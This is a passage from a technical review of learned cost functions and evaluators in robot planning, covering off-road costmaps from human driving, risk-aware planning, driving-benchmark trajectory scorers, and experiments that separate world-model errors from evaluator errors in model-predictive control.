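Misjudging the cost of one cell can make a planner choose a much worse route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a direct route of 10 cells or a detour of 16, and the network gives every cell a cost of 1. The planner chooses the direct route because its total cost is lower. But one cell on that route contains a ditch and has a true cost of 50, so the route's true cost is 9 + 50 = 59, compared with 16 for the detour. The network misjudged only one of the 26 cells. The same mistake on the detour would have done no harm, because the robot would not have gone that way.

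### Costs from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from routes that people drove and looks for costs that would make a planner choose the same routes. Many sets of costs would do, so the usual version, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that drivers are imperfect and that a route becomes exponentially less likely as its total cost rises:

$$p_\theta(\xi) = \frac{e^{-C_\theta(\xi)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(\xi_i)$$

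Here $\xi_i$ is the $i$-th human route, $C_\theta(\xi)$ is the total cost of a route according to a network with weights $\theta$, and $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In each round of training, the network produces a costmap, the planner plans on it, and the software compares the result with the human route. The update pushes the cost of each cell $s$ in proportion to

$$\mu_{\text{planner}}(s) - \mu_{\text{driver}}(s),$$

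the difference between how often the planner and the driver visit it. Cells that only the planner visits become more expensive, and cells that only the driver visits become cheaper.

Training of this kind uses the planner to find the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the training data include the ditch, and the driver took the detour. The planner goes through the ditch, so training raises the cost of that cell. Once the cost passes 7, the direct route scores more than 16 and the planner switches to the detour. The corrections then fade, and the cost doesn't keep rising towards 50, because the driver's route shows that the ditch was worth avoiding but not how bad it would have been. Training doesn't correct the costs of cells that neither the planner nor the driver visits.

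In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained one cost network on 320 scenes of people driving along straight, flat roads and another on 320 scenes of people driving around pits. On new scenes with pits, the planner went straight across the pits when it used the first network's costs and around them when it used the second's. The researchers then kept the pit scenes but replaced the human routes with artificial ones that crossed the pits, as a more capable vehicle might. A network trained on these routes gave pits a lower cost than flat road. All the planning was done on recorded laser maps, and no vehicle drove the planned routes.

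Other versions of IRL put a different planner inside the training loop. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, assume that a driver picks each action with a probability that falls exponentially as the cost of the best route starting with that action rises. A shortest-path search can compute those costs by exploring only the promising part of the map, which is faster than processing every cell. They tested the method in simulated grid worlds and a driving simulator.

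All these methods depend on the drivers' demonstrations. Zucker and Bagnell avoid this by learning from the outcomes of the system's own runs. Their program played 100 practice games of a simulated marble maze, adjusted the planner's costs according to the reward, and learned to put high costs near the holes. This training is practical in simulation, where the marble can fall into holes as often as needed, but not on a real vehicle.

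### Costs from the robot's own movement

A real robot can still learn from milder difficulties. Wild Visual Navigation, a system that Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, rates ground by how well a four-legged robot keeps to the velocity an operator or planner asks for. If $\bar v$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ the measured one, the error and the resulting score are

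$$v_{\text{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar v_x - v_x)^2 + (\bar v_y - v_y)^2\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(v_{\text{err}} - v_{\text{thr}})}}.$$

The score $\tau$ is near 1 where the robot moves freely and near 0 where it has difficulty moving. It equals 0.5 when the error reaches the threshold $v_{\text{thr}}$, and $k$ controls how sharply the score falls there. The software projects each score back onto earlier camera images of the same ground. During the drive, a small network learns to predict the score from how the ground looks.

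Most of each image shows ground that the robot has never crossed. Training treats this ground as impassable, but gives that assumption little weight where the ground resembles what the robot has already crossed. A second output of the network is used to judge the resemblance. It learns to reconstruct the visual features of crossed ground from a compressed version, and it reconstructs unfamiliar ground poorly. The network has to learn about ditches from this rule, because operators don't walk the robot into them to collect scores.

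In a wood, an operator drove the robot through loose dirt and grass for two minutes. The robot then reached all eight goals by itself, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees. In a park, Frey and colleagues taught the robot on a footpath for less than two minutes, then switched the learning off and let it follow the path in three runs of 0.55 km, 0.5 km and 1.4 km. They corrected its heading at some junctions and had to intervene where it mistook muddy patches for the path. For the 0.5 km run, they had raised the tolerated false-positive rate from 15% to 30%, and the robot headed for very muddy grass that looked like the path.

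Frey and colleagues compared their method with two geometric ones on maps of a forest, but they did not run a rival system on these routes. On the maps, the geometric methods marked high grass as an obstacle, although the robot could walk through it. Frey and colleagues also measured how well the learned scores carry over to other places. A network trained in grassland classified forest images with 73% accuracy, compared with 82% for one trained in the forest. The sites were a few kilometres apart, and the recordings came from the same day.

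### Costs with an estimate of risk

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues trained 16 cost networks on about an hour of human driving. The planner can treat a map cell's cost as uncertain when the networks' predictions for it differ.

The simplest way to use the disagreement is to add a penalty, so that a cell's score is its average cost plus a weight times the spread of the predictions. Suppose the networks agree about every cell in the earlier example except the ditch, where the average is still 1 but the spread is 4. With a weight of 2, the ditch cell scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. The direct route then scores 9 + 9 = 18 and the detour still scores 16, so the planner takes the detour. The ditch cell's score is still far below its true cost of 50, but any weight above 1.5 makes it high enough to change the planner's choice.

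The penalty works here because almost all the uncertainty is in one cell. If the whole area were unfamiliar and every other cell on both routes had a spread of 0.5, each of those cells would score 2. The direct route would then score 18 + 9 = 27 and the detour 32, so the robot would take the direct route into the ditch. The penalty also fails if all the networks make the same mistake, which is a real possibility when they share training data. And if the doubtful cell holds only tall grass with a true cost of 1, the detour adds 6 to the cost of the trip for no benefit.

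Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues used a related measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst part of the distribution:

$$\text{CVaR}_\nu(C) = E\left[\,C \mid C \geq q_\nu\,\right]$$

Here $q_\nu$ is the cost that a fraction $\nu$ of the predictions fall below. At $\nu = 0$, CVaR is the ordinary average of the predictions, and at $\nu = 0.9$ it is the average of the highest tenth. A negative $\nu$ averages the lowest predictions instead, which makes the vehicle bolder. A high prediction from a single network can be enough to change the route. If 16 networks gave the ditch cell a cost of 0 and a seventeenth gave it 17, the average would be 1 and the spread 4, as in the example, but the CVaR at $\nu = 0.9$ would be 10, high enough for the robot to go around the ditch.

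The test course was a 1.6 km loop near Pittsburgh with slopes and tall grass, and only the costmap in the vehicle's software changed between versions. The safety driver intervened 7 times with a conventional map that treats tall objects as obstacles. With learned costs, the driver intervened 3 times at $\nu = 0$ and 4 times each at $\nu = 0.9$ and $\nu = -0.9$. Caution changed the vehicle's routes, mostly by steering it around grass, but did not reduce the number of interventions. Each version drove the course roughly once. Two equally reliable systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence that learned costs are better.

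A separate test on recorded drives supports the learned costs more clearly. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues measured how far planned paths strayed from human ones, so lower scores are better. The obstacle map scored 3.22 and the best neural network scored 1.79. A simple weighted sum of the 12 map features, with weights learned in the same way, scored 1.85, so most of the gain came from learning the costs rather than from using a complex network. But the weighted sums barely reacted to changes in $\nu$, so the planner had almost no warning of uncertain ground.

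### TravSUITE: a trial in snow

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent winter trial, in which a larger system drove a full-size ATV around a snow-covered 1.4 km course with trails, open ground, vegetation and man-made obstacles. The system was trained on roughly four hours of human driving. Its network uses camera images as well as laser scans, and predicts a maximum speed for each cell along with the cost. It also fills in parts of the map that the sensors haven't seen yet, which it learns to do from complete maps built afterwards from measurements the vehicle made as it drove on. A single network, rather than 16, predicts a probability distribution over each cell's cost, and the planner uses the CVaR of that distribution.

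They compared four versions. A safety operator intervened when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no filling-in | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Learned costs with filling-in | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula on the filled-in map | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs with filling-in and CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

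Two of the failures closely resemble the ditch. In one, traffic cones stood across the trail, and the training data had contained none. The version with learned costs and filling-in gave the cones a low cost and planned a path straight through them. The hand-designed formula also failed, because the map barely distinguished the cones from the tall vegetation beside them. With CVaR, the network's uncertainty about the cones raised their cost enough for the planner to go around them through the grass. In the other failure, the version without filling-in gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view. The next waypoint lay directly beyond the vegetation, so the ATV drove into it and got stuck in a dead end. The other versions predicted that the hidden ground probably had a high cost and took a longer path on the trail.

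Triest, Shaban and colleagues summarise the trial as 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speed. The first figure fits the table only if each collision counts twice, as a collision and as an intervention. Interventions alone fell from 4 to 1, or 75%, and average speed rose by just under 4%. Both comparisons are with the weakest version. With the hand-designed formula, whose coefficients the researchers had adjusted by IRL, the vehicle needed no more interventions than with the risk-aware version and drove 16% faster, although it had a collision. The trial had too few events to rank these two. It is better evidence about the cones and the hidden vegetation, where the researchers could trace each failure to particular cells on the map.

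The risk-aware version also relies on a hand-written rule that raises $\nu$ when the vehicle is moving fast, which makes the planner more cautious, and lowers it when the vehicle is slow. For most of the course $\nu$ stayed at its maximum of 0.8, but it fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in a few places with dense vegetation. The rule helps a vehicle that has stopped for harmless grass, but it would also make the planner less cautious in front of an obstacle that the vehicle was right to stop for.

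### Road driving

Other road users move, so a road planner also needs costs that change over time. The Neural Motion Planner of 2019 predicted a "cost volume", which holds a cost for each place at each of several future moments. The system sampled physically possible trajectories, added up the costs along each and chose the one with the lowest total.

Many recent planners skip the map and score whole trajectories, often starting from a fixed list, or vocabulary. *DriveSuprim* (2025) narrows 8,192 trajectories to 256 before scoring them more carefully. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 candidates, then filters these to 400. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026), a conventional controller steers along the selected trajectory. A learned branch then averages its own steering and throttle commands with the controller's,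 so the optimizer's choice only partly determines what the car does.

Most published comparisons use NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. A simulator plays out each planned trajectory, usually four seconds long, and fixed rules score it out of 100 for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and so on. The second version adds rules such as obeying traffic lights. Because the rules can score any trajectory, researchers can check whether the learned scorer picked a good one, which is rarely possible in off-road driving.

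Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveTTO*, ran this check on six planners by adding 960 candidates to the 64 each scorer already had. For every planner, the best available trajectory improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the one the scorer selected got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Requiring a second scorer to agree recovered about as many points as the selected trajectories had lost. In one scene, shifting the requested endpoint by only 5 cm changed the score from 100 to 0.

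Whether search helps depends heavily on the scorer. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) at the Valeo.ai laboratory used the cross-entropy method to search for new trajectories near the one a planner had proposed. They started from DrivoR, a planner that scores 54.6 on the hard scenes of NAVSIM's second version, and guided the search with three different scorers.

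| Scorer guiding the search | Score after search | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 56.3 | not needed |
| *SparseDriveV2* | 40.1 | 54.8 |
| GTRS-A | 24.7 | 54.2 |

DrivoR's scorer learned from trajectories that a network generated freely, while the other two learned only from fixed vocabularies. Xu and colleagues think this is why those two fail when the search leaves the vocabulary. An ordinary ranking test can miss the problem. When GTRS-A's scorer only reranked candidates from another planner, Hydra-MDP, the result hardly changed (40.3 instead of 40.9). The safeguards stop the search when the scorer's confidence drops and accept a new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also prefers it. They prevent the damage but remove nearly all the benefit of searching.

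Search can make plans worse even with a good scorer. On a small set of validation scenes, results with DrivoR's scorer peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. On the hard scenes, search improved the average result for every planner tested, but for the three planners that Xu and colleagues examined in detail, it made the result worse in 21% to 35% of cases. Rao and colleagues' full system, which uses two scorers, had similarly mixed results on easier scenes. It raised the score above zero in about 102 of the 198 scenes where the original plan scored zero, but lowered it to zero in about 41 scenes where the original plan had scored above zero.

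#### Comparison with policies that give a single plan

Driving researchers use "end-to-end" both for policies that output a single plan and for planners that score many candidates, so the label is confusing here. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports the strongest result for a single-plan policy, with 59.4 on the hard scenes and 95.5 on the first version's standard scenes. The two-scorer system of Rao and colleagues scores 57.1 and 95.5. On this benchmark, then, a planner that doesn't search at run time can match or beat the best planners that score candidates.

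The policy still relied on selection in training, since it learned to imitate a teacher that sampled 16 plans and took the best one. The teacher also had access to the true positions of everything in the scene, and it scored 62.1 on the hard scenes. The policy and Rao and colleagues' system also differ in their networks and training data, so the 2.3-point gap between them on the hard scenes doesn't isolate the effect of search.

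The scores are also an imperfect measure of good driving. Recorded human drivers score 94.8 on the standard scenes, below several of these planners. The human drivers have no collisions but lose points for slower progress. The results also don't come from real cars in traffic. In HUGSIM, a simulator where each plan affects the next camera images, Rao and colleagues raised DrivoR's score from 34.0 to 38.1 under identical route commands. But the simulator waits for each plan, and their full system takes a median of 1.31 seconds per plan on the NAVSIM scenes.

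### How much a clean run can establish

A field trial shows how a system performs on the terrain covered in the trial. If the costmap changes but the vehicle and planner stay the same, as in the Pittsburgh trial, a large enough difference in interventions is good evidence about the costmap. A single failure can also be informative when the costmap shows which cell caused it. Rare, severe errors are much harder to measure.

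If severe failures happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $L$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda L}$, which stays above 5% for rates up to about $3/L$. The risk-aware version of TravSUITE had no collision in 1.4 km, which by this standard is compatible with any rate up to about two collisions per kilometre. To show that the rate is below one per 1,000 km, it would have to drive about 3,000 km without a collision, which would take about 186 hours at its average speed in the trial. The test would have to be repeated after any substantial change to the network.

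Even that calculation applies only to ground like the test course. The TravSUITE trial took place at the site where the researchers had collected most of their data, so the system could make more errors in a new region. The safety operator also affects the results. When the operator takes over before a crash, the researchers can't tell how serious it would have been. The operator then drives past the obstacle, so it can't cause a second failure.

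Tests on recorded data are cheaper than field trials and cover more situations. Viswanath and colleagues compared routes planned on their costmap with 356 routes that people had driven. The average gap was 61.3 m, against 68.4 m for the best alternative, which they had tuned separately for each site. But a route can be close to a human one and still cross a ditch. The 12,146 standard scenes that Rao and colleagues used amount to about 13.5 hours of planned driving, which is enough to measure a failure rate of one scene in a hundred but far too little to measure one in a million.

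## Simulation experiments with model-predictive control

In a simulator, researchers can restore the exact state before a decision, which they can seldom do with a real vehicle on a test course. They can then execute the plans that the planner rejected, or replace a learned part with an exact one. Such experiments on model-predictive control (MPC) can separate the evaluator's errors from the world model's. They have found both kinds of error, and which matters more depends largely on the task.

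### The control loop and the cross-entropy method

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used MPC to control a simulated robot arm, with a picture of the finished task as the goal. Their optimizer, like that of the ball's planner, was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It goes through these steps at every decision:

1. Draw 100 candidate plans. A plan covers five control steps, with two commands per step and four numbers per command, so it is a list of 40 numbers. Each number comes from its own normal distribution, initially with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the software clips it to lie between −1 and 1.
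2. Roll out each plan: the world model predicts the embedding of the scene after every control step.
3. Score each plan by how close its predicted embeddings ever come to the goal picture's embedding.
4. Keep the ten plans with the best scores, known as the elites.
5. Refit the distributions, so that each of the 40 numbers gets the mean and standard deviation that it has among the elites.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with the new distributions, for three rounds in total.
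7. Execute the first control step of the final mean plan, take a new picture and start again. The old mean, shifted forward by one step, is the new starting point.

Step 5 can be written as

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} a_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} (a_{ij} - \mu_j)^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of elites and $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in plan $i$. The planner executes the mean of the elites, which it has never scored. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs straight into it.

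The refitting also limits how far CEM can search. Suppose the score keeps improving as one of the numbers rises, and there is no clipping. Refitting to the best tenth of a large sample moves the mean up by about 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the spread to 0.41 of its former size. Each round therefore moves the mean only 0.41 times as far as the one before, so the mean never moves more than about 3 of the original standard deviations from its starting point, however many rounds the planner runs.

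Gradient-based planning does not rely on random variation to improve a plan. The world model and the score are usually both differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, and it repeatedly adjusts the whole plan in the direction that lowers it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus an error $\epsilon(a)$, the amount by which the prediction is too optimistic. Each adjustment then follows

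$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

The first term on the right points towards better plans, and the second towards more overrated ones. Even a tiny error can dominate the combined direction. For example, an error of $0.01 \sin(1000a)$ is never larger than 0.01, so it would hardly affect a comparison between two clearly different plans, but its slope reaches 10.

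### Three sources of error

A plan can fail because the world model predicts its outcome wrongly, because the evaluator scores a correctly predicted outcome wrongly, or because the optimizer stops before it finds a good plan that the other two parts would have rated highly. The bound on a planner's regret in You et al. combines the first two errors in a single gap between predicted and true cost.

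Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate evaluator errors from world-model errors by scoring each plan twice. They use the evaluator to score the outcome that the world model predicts, then the outcome that the simulator produces when it executes the plan. They compare both rankings with the physical distance to the goal. If only the second ranking is good, the problem is in the world model's predictions. If both rankings are bad, better prediction won't help, because the evaluator misjudges even the simulator's outcomes. To check the optimizer, researchers can rerun the search with more candidates or a different random start.

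Some systems in these experiments use learned step rewards as the evaluator, often with a learned terminal value. Many use goal distance, the embedding distance that the ball's planner originally minimised. The distance formula is hand-written, but the embedding is learned, so training determines which scenes count as close together.

### Short plans and distant goals

Alrasheed and colleagues tested their planner on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. They gave it 20 attempts at each. An expert program needs between 16 and 53 control steps to complete them, so a plan of five steps ends well short of the goal. They compared planners that look 5 and 30 steps ahead, with and without new pictures during the attempt:

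| | 5 steps ahead | 30 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First picture only | 23% | 36% |
| New picture after every control step | 30% | 52% |

Replanning from new pictures added only 7 points when the plans were short. Looking further ahead added more. It took six times as much computation, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, because the longer plans still succeeded in 47% of attempts when the number of candidates was cut from 100 to 17 to equalise computation. The exception was closing a door without replanning from new pictures, where looking further ahead lowered success from 85% to 35%.

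Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself to test whether prediction errors explained the poor results of short plans. They kept the lookahead at five steps and gave the planner intermediate targets from an expert's run. The planner succeeded in 92% of attempts with targets five steps ahead and in 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. With the learned world model, the success rates were 76% and 40%. Prediction errors therefore seem to matter for near targets and hardly at all for distant ones. The comparison is imperfect because the planner with the simulator measured physical distances between the hand, the objects and their target positions, while the planner with the learned model measured distances between embeddings.

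Goal distance fails here as it did for the ball behind the wall. The hand may have to move away from an object before grasping it, and a five-step plan ends before this detour reduces the distance to the goal. On the task of closing a drawer, the expert's own next five steps scored worse than about 75% of random action sequences. When the planner looked all twenty steps ahead to the target, the expert's actions scored better than every random sequence. Searching ten times as many short plans didn't help on three tasks where the planner had always failed. It still had 0 successes in 60 attempts.

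The planner did better when it chose among actions proposed by another system. Alrasheed and colleagues took a trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, had it propose eight action sequences at each step, and executed the one whose predicted outcome was closest to a nearby target. Success rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On the seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, selecting with the learned world model gave 82% of the gain from selecting with the exact simulator. Part of the gain depends on the targets, which came from an expert's run that the policy alone did not have. But the same targets with an untrained world model gave worse results than the policy alone. On tasks with new objects or movements, selection raised success only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because few of the proposals were any good.

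### More search on the same decision

Liu and colleagues tested how longer optimisation affects a plan. They saved 720 states in which the planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze had to make a decision. From each state, they executed the plans that gradient search had reached after different numbers of updates. The remaining distance to the planner's current target was 25.3 with no updates, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 10 updates, but the predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and actual distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Both distances use the same embedding and formula, so the gap came from the world model.

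Another test measured how well the model ranks plans from different sources. For eight action sequences from the training data, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the real one. For eight plans from separate gradient searches, the correlation was −0.03, and the top-ranked plan was the best of the eight in 12% of cases, about as often as a random pick. Plans produced by a long search may be more alike and therefore harder to rank, but the model also overrated them by 17.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for the recorded sequences.

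The random start also mattered a great deal. In three runs on the same 50 maze tasks, gradient search succeeded on 68%, 80% and 68%, and it solved 46 of the 50 tasks at least once. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the search often misses plans within its reach. But a planner with an independent 72% chance on every task would solve about 49 of the 50 at least once in three runs, so 46 is less impressive than it looks. The variation between runs is still real, and using five times as many starting plans did not remove it, with average success at 70%.

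Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, isolated the effect of extra search at a single decision. In the PushT task, a disc-shaped pusher moves a T-shaped block into a target pose. Chen's optimizer is a small trained network that adjusts the plan using the gradient of the goal distance. Chen tested eight scenes with each of two related world models, for 16 cases. In each case, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 optimizer updates and every later decision 8.

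The system succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases respectively. Extra updates didn't rescue a single failing case, and in the two cases that changed, the plan with the better score led to failure:

| World model | Updates | Predicted cost of chosen plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 19.7 | Success |
| Original | 8 or 12 | 10.3 | Failure |
| Fine-tuned | 4 or 8 | 21.7 | Success |
| Fine-tuned | 12 | 7.5 | Failure |

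Both cases come from the same scene, and the results in the other seven scenes did not change with the number of updates. This is therefore only one example of harmful search, and almost nothing can be inferred from it about how common such harm is. Chen didn't isolate the cause. The world model may have mispredicted the contact between pusher and block, the goal distance may have been a poor guide, or the later decisions may have been poorly suited to the new situation.

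A comparison of whole controllers on 16 other scenes is hard to interpret for similar reasons. With the same world model, an adapted version of CEM solved 2 scenes, ordinary gradient search 7, Chen's optimizer 8, and an earlier trained controller called LePlanner all 16. The world model was evidently good enough for a controller to solve every scene. But LePlanner has a different training objective and a different search method, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

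### Which prediction errors matter

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error, which counts every feature of the scene equally. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world to show what this misses. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for this, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a coloured light. The decision-relevant prediction error is

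$$\text{DRPE} = E\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

where $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ and $s_{t,j}$ are the predicted and true values of feature $j$ after $t$ steps, and $H$ is the number of steps. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much the value of the state changes when only feature $j$ changes. It is zero for the distractions.

Wang and colleagues added noise to an exact model of the grid world. A version with noise only on the distractions had a total error of 0.151 and reached the goal in 97% of attempts. Another, with most of its noise on the relevant features, had nearly the same total error (0.152) but reached the goal in 37%. Across 48 such models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for DRPE.

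The planner scored the end of each plan with an exact table of values, so looking further ahead had no evaluator error to correct and could only add prediction errors. Noise on the relevant features did more harm as the planner searched deeper, while noise on the distractions did no harm at any depth.

For seven world models that Wang and colleagues trained from data, DRPE was no better a guide than total error. One model was trained on random movements, which rarely include picking up the key. Its average errors on the relevant features were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would have the key after picking it up. Every plan through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. An average over ordinary behaviour can miss such an event even when the weights are right. The weights also depend on the task. When the light determined which of two goals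 was safe, errors about its colour became harmful. The weights are hard to obtain as well, and an attempt to estimate them from data failed.

Min and colleagues divide prediction error differently, into a part that is the same for all candidate plans and a part that differs between them. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two plans really end at 2 and 3. If the model predicts 12 and 13, both errors are large, but the ranking is right. If it predicts 3 and 2, both errors are small and the ranking is wrong. (Shared errors aren't always harmless: predictions of −8 and −7 would also reverse the ranking.)

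The experiments covered four kinds of world model on four tasks. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations, but in six of these, correcting the smaller part improved the choice of plans more. In a separate test of a fifth model on two tasks, correcting the shared part worked better. Developers therefore can't reliably tell from the size of an error component whether it is the one to fix. In an extreme case, a model was trained without a term that keeps embeddings distinct. Its prediction error fell ten-thousandfold, because nearly identical embeddings are easy to predict, but its success rate fell on every task.

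Scoring each plan on both its predicted and its real outcome showed how much of the ranking error came from the predictions. On PushT, the fifth model's rank correlation with physical distance rose from 0.19 to 0.63 when the evaluator scored real outcomes instead of predicted ones. It rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, and stayed near zero on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Better predictions would therefore fix most of the ranking error on Reacher, only part of it on PushT and none of it on Cube.

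### Learned critics in place of goal distance

If goal distance is the problem, a designer can replace it without changing the world model. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, did this for a two-room task like the one with the ball and the doorway. With goal distance as the score, the planner reached 47 of 50 goals that were 25 steps away but only 13 of 50 that were 100 steps away. The world model's predictions were still informative 75 steps ahead, but the planner used only the first 25 steps.

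The goal distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, levelled off, and fell beyond about 120 units. A planner far from the goal could therefore improve its score by moving away, and 26 of the 37 failed runs ended further from the goal than they started.

Singh tried two replacements without retraining the world model. The first reads the position from the embedding with a linear formula and measures ordinary distance. It reached 44 of the 50 distant goals. The second is a critic, here a small network that estimates how many steps separate two scenes. It was trained on the number of frames between pictures in recorded runs, and it reached 49 of 50. The critic was less accurate than the formula about straight-line distance, but unlike the formula, it could take the wall into account. Its estimates were 24% higher for states on the far side of the wall than for equally distant states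 in the same room.

The critic did much worse with a second world model, released by the method's original developers. The planner reached 7 of 50 distant goals using goal distance, 35 using the linear formula and 17 using the critic. The first version of the critic was trained on embeddings of real pictures, but the planner gave it predicted embeddings, on which its error was 74% higher. Training on both kinds cut the difference to 11%, and the 17 successes came from this version. A learned evaluator can thus be out of distribution as soon as the planner uses it, even before the search favors plans that it scores wrongly. Singh tested a single environment and one training run of each world model.

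*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* tests three standard planners (CEM, MPPI and gradient search) with goal distance and with a learned critic, on three tasks and two world models. The critic gave better results than goal distance in 27 of 36 comparisons. With one of the world models, it raised CEM's success rate on distant goals in the two-room task from 13% to 73%. On Cube the critic was better in all 12 comparisons, but on Reacher it was worse in 8 of 12. CEM's results on Reacher fell the most. At the looser tolerance, its success rate dropped from 98.7% to 88.0% on one world model and from 96.7% to 75.3% on the other. CEM may have exploited the critic's errors more thoroughly than the other planners did, but the experiment doesn't test this.

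The same work proves that accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful goal distance. Suppose a world model predicts perfectly, and two goals lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ from the current state in its embedding, so the first is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the predictions perfect, but it moves the first goal to $(10, 0)$, so the second is now closer. Training that rewards only accurate prediction does not favor either embedding.

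Some researchers therefore build the desired distance into training. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the image network so that distance in the embedding approximates the remaining cost of reaching a goal, and reports that this gives better planning than prediction-based training. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) keeps the existing predictor and uses progress towards the goal to train a separate cost function.

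Even with a good critic, the optimizer and the world model can still cause errors. In *Reinforced Planning*, the trained optimizer reached 99% of the distant goals in the two-room task, while CEM reached 73% with the same world model and critic. On Cube, one world model predicted that the arm would pick up the cube even when the grasp missed it, and the optimizer came to rely on such grasps.

### When the planner and the policy differ

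A learned terminal value has a problem of its own in systems that keep learning as they plan. TD-MPC, a widely used family of such controllers, trains a value function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. It also trains a policy $\pi$ that proposes actions. The basic training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})).$$

The planner chose the action that led to the reward $r_t$ and the state $s_{t+1}$, but the next action in the formula comes from the policy. Suppose the planner always takes an action worth 6 in some state, while $Q$ wrongly assigns 10 to another action that is worth 4. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high $Q$, so the policy picks the second action, and the target treats the state as worth 10. The planner never executes that action, so the recorded data contain no outcome that would correct the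 error. Because the planner adds $Q$ at the end of each plan, it favours plans that end in the overrated state.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces persistent overestimation in TD-MPC to this mismatch, and its analysis shows that the planner amplifies the resulting errors. Its remedy is to keep the policy close to the planner's recorded behaviour. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) extends the method, partly by including up to three steps of recorded reward in the training target before relying on $Q$.

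Boyalakuntla and colleagues' results on simulated humanoid robots vary greatly. The average return rose from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdle task, but the standard deviations between training runs were 255 and 200. On 5 of the 13 humanoid tasks, the average return fell. Removing the longer targets from the full method lowered the return on the balancing task to 186 but raised it on the hurdle task to 530. They didn't measure whether the value estimates became more accurate, so their experiments are weak evidence about the mismatch.

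### How often the evaluator is at fault

Six of the studies used tests that can assign blame to a part of the system:

| Study | Test | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Exact simulator in place of the world model | Evaluator for distant targets; probably the world model for part of the failures with near ones |
| Singh | New score, same world model and optimizer | Evaluator |
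| *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* | New score, same world models and optimizers | Evaluator in 23 of 24 comparisons on the two-room task and Cube, and in 4 of 12 on Reacher |
| Min and colleagues | Same score on predicted and real outcomes | World model in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, evaluator in 5, unclear in 4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Predicted and real results of the same plans | World model |
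| Wang and colleagues | Noise in the world model, exact evaluator | World model, by design |

The evaluator is at fault in four of the six studies. This isn't an estimate of how often evaluators fail in general, because the studies share several tasks and world models, and most of the failing evaluators are goal distances, which were not trained to measure progress.

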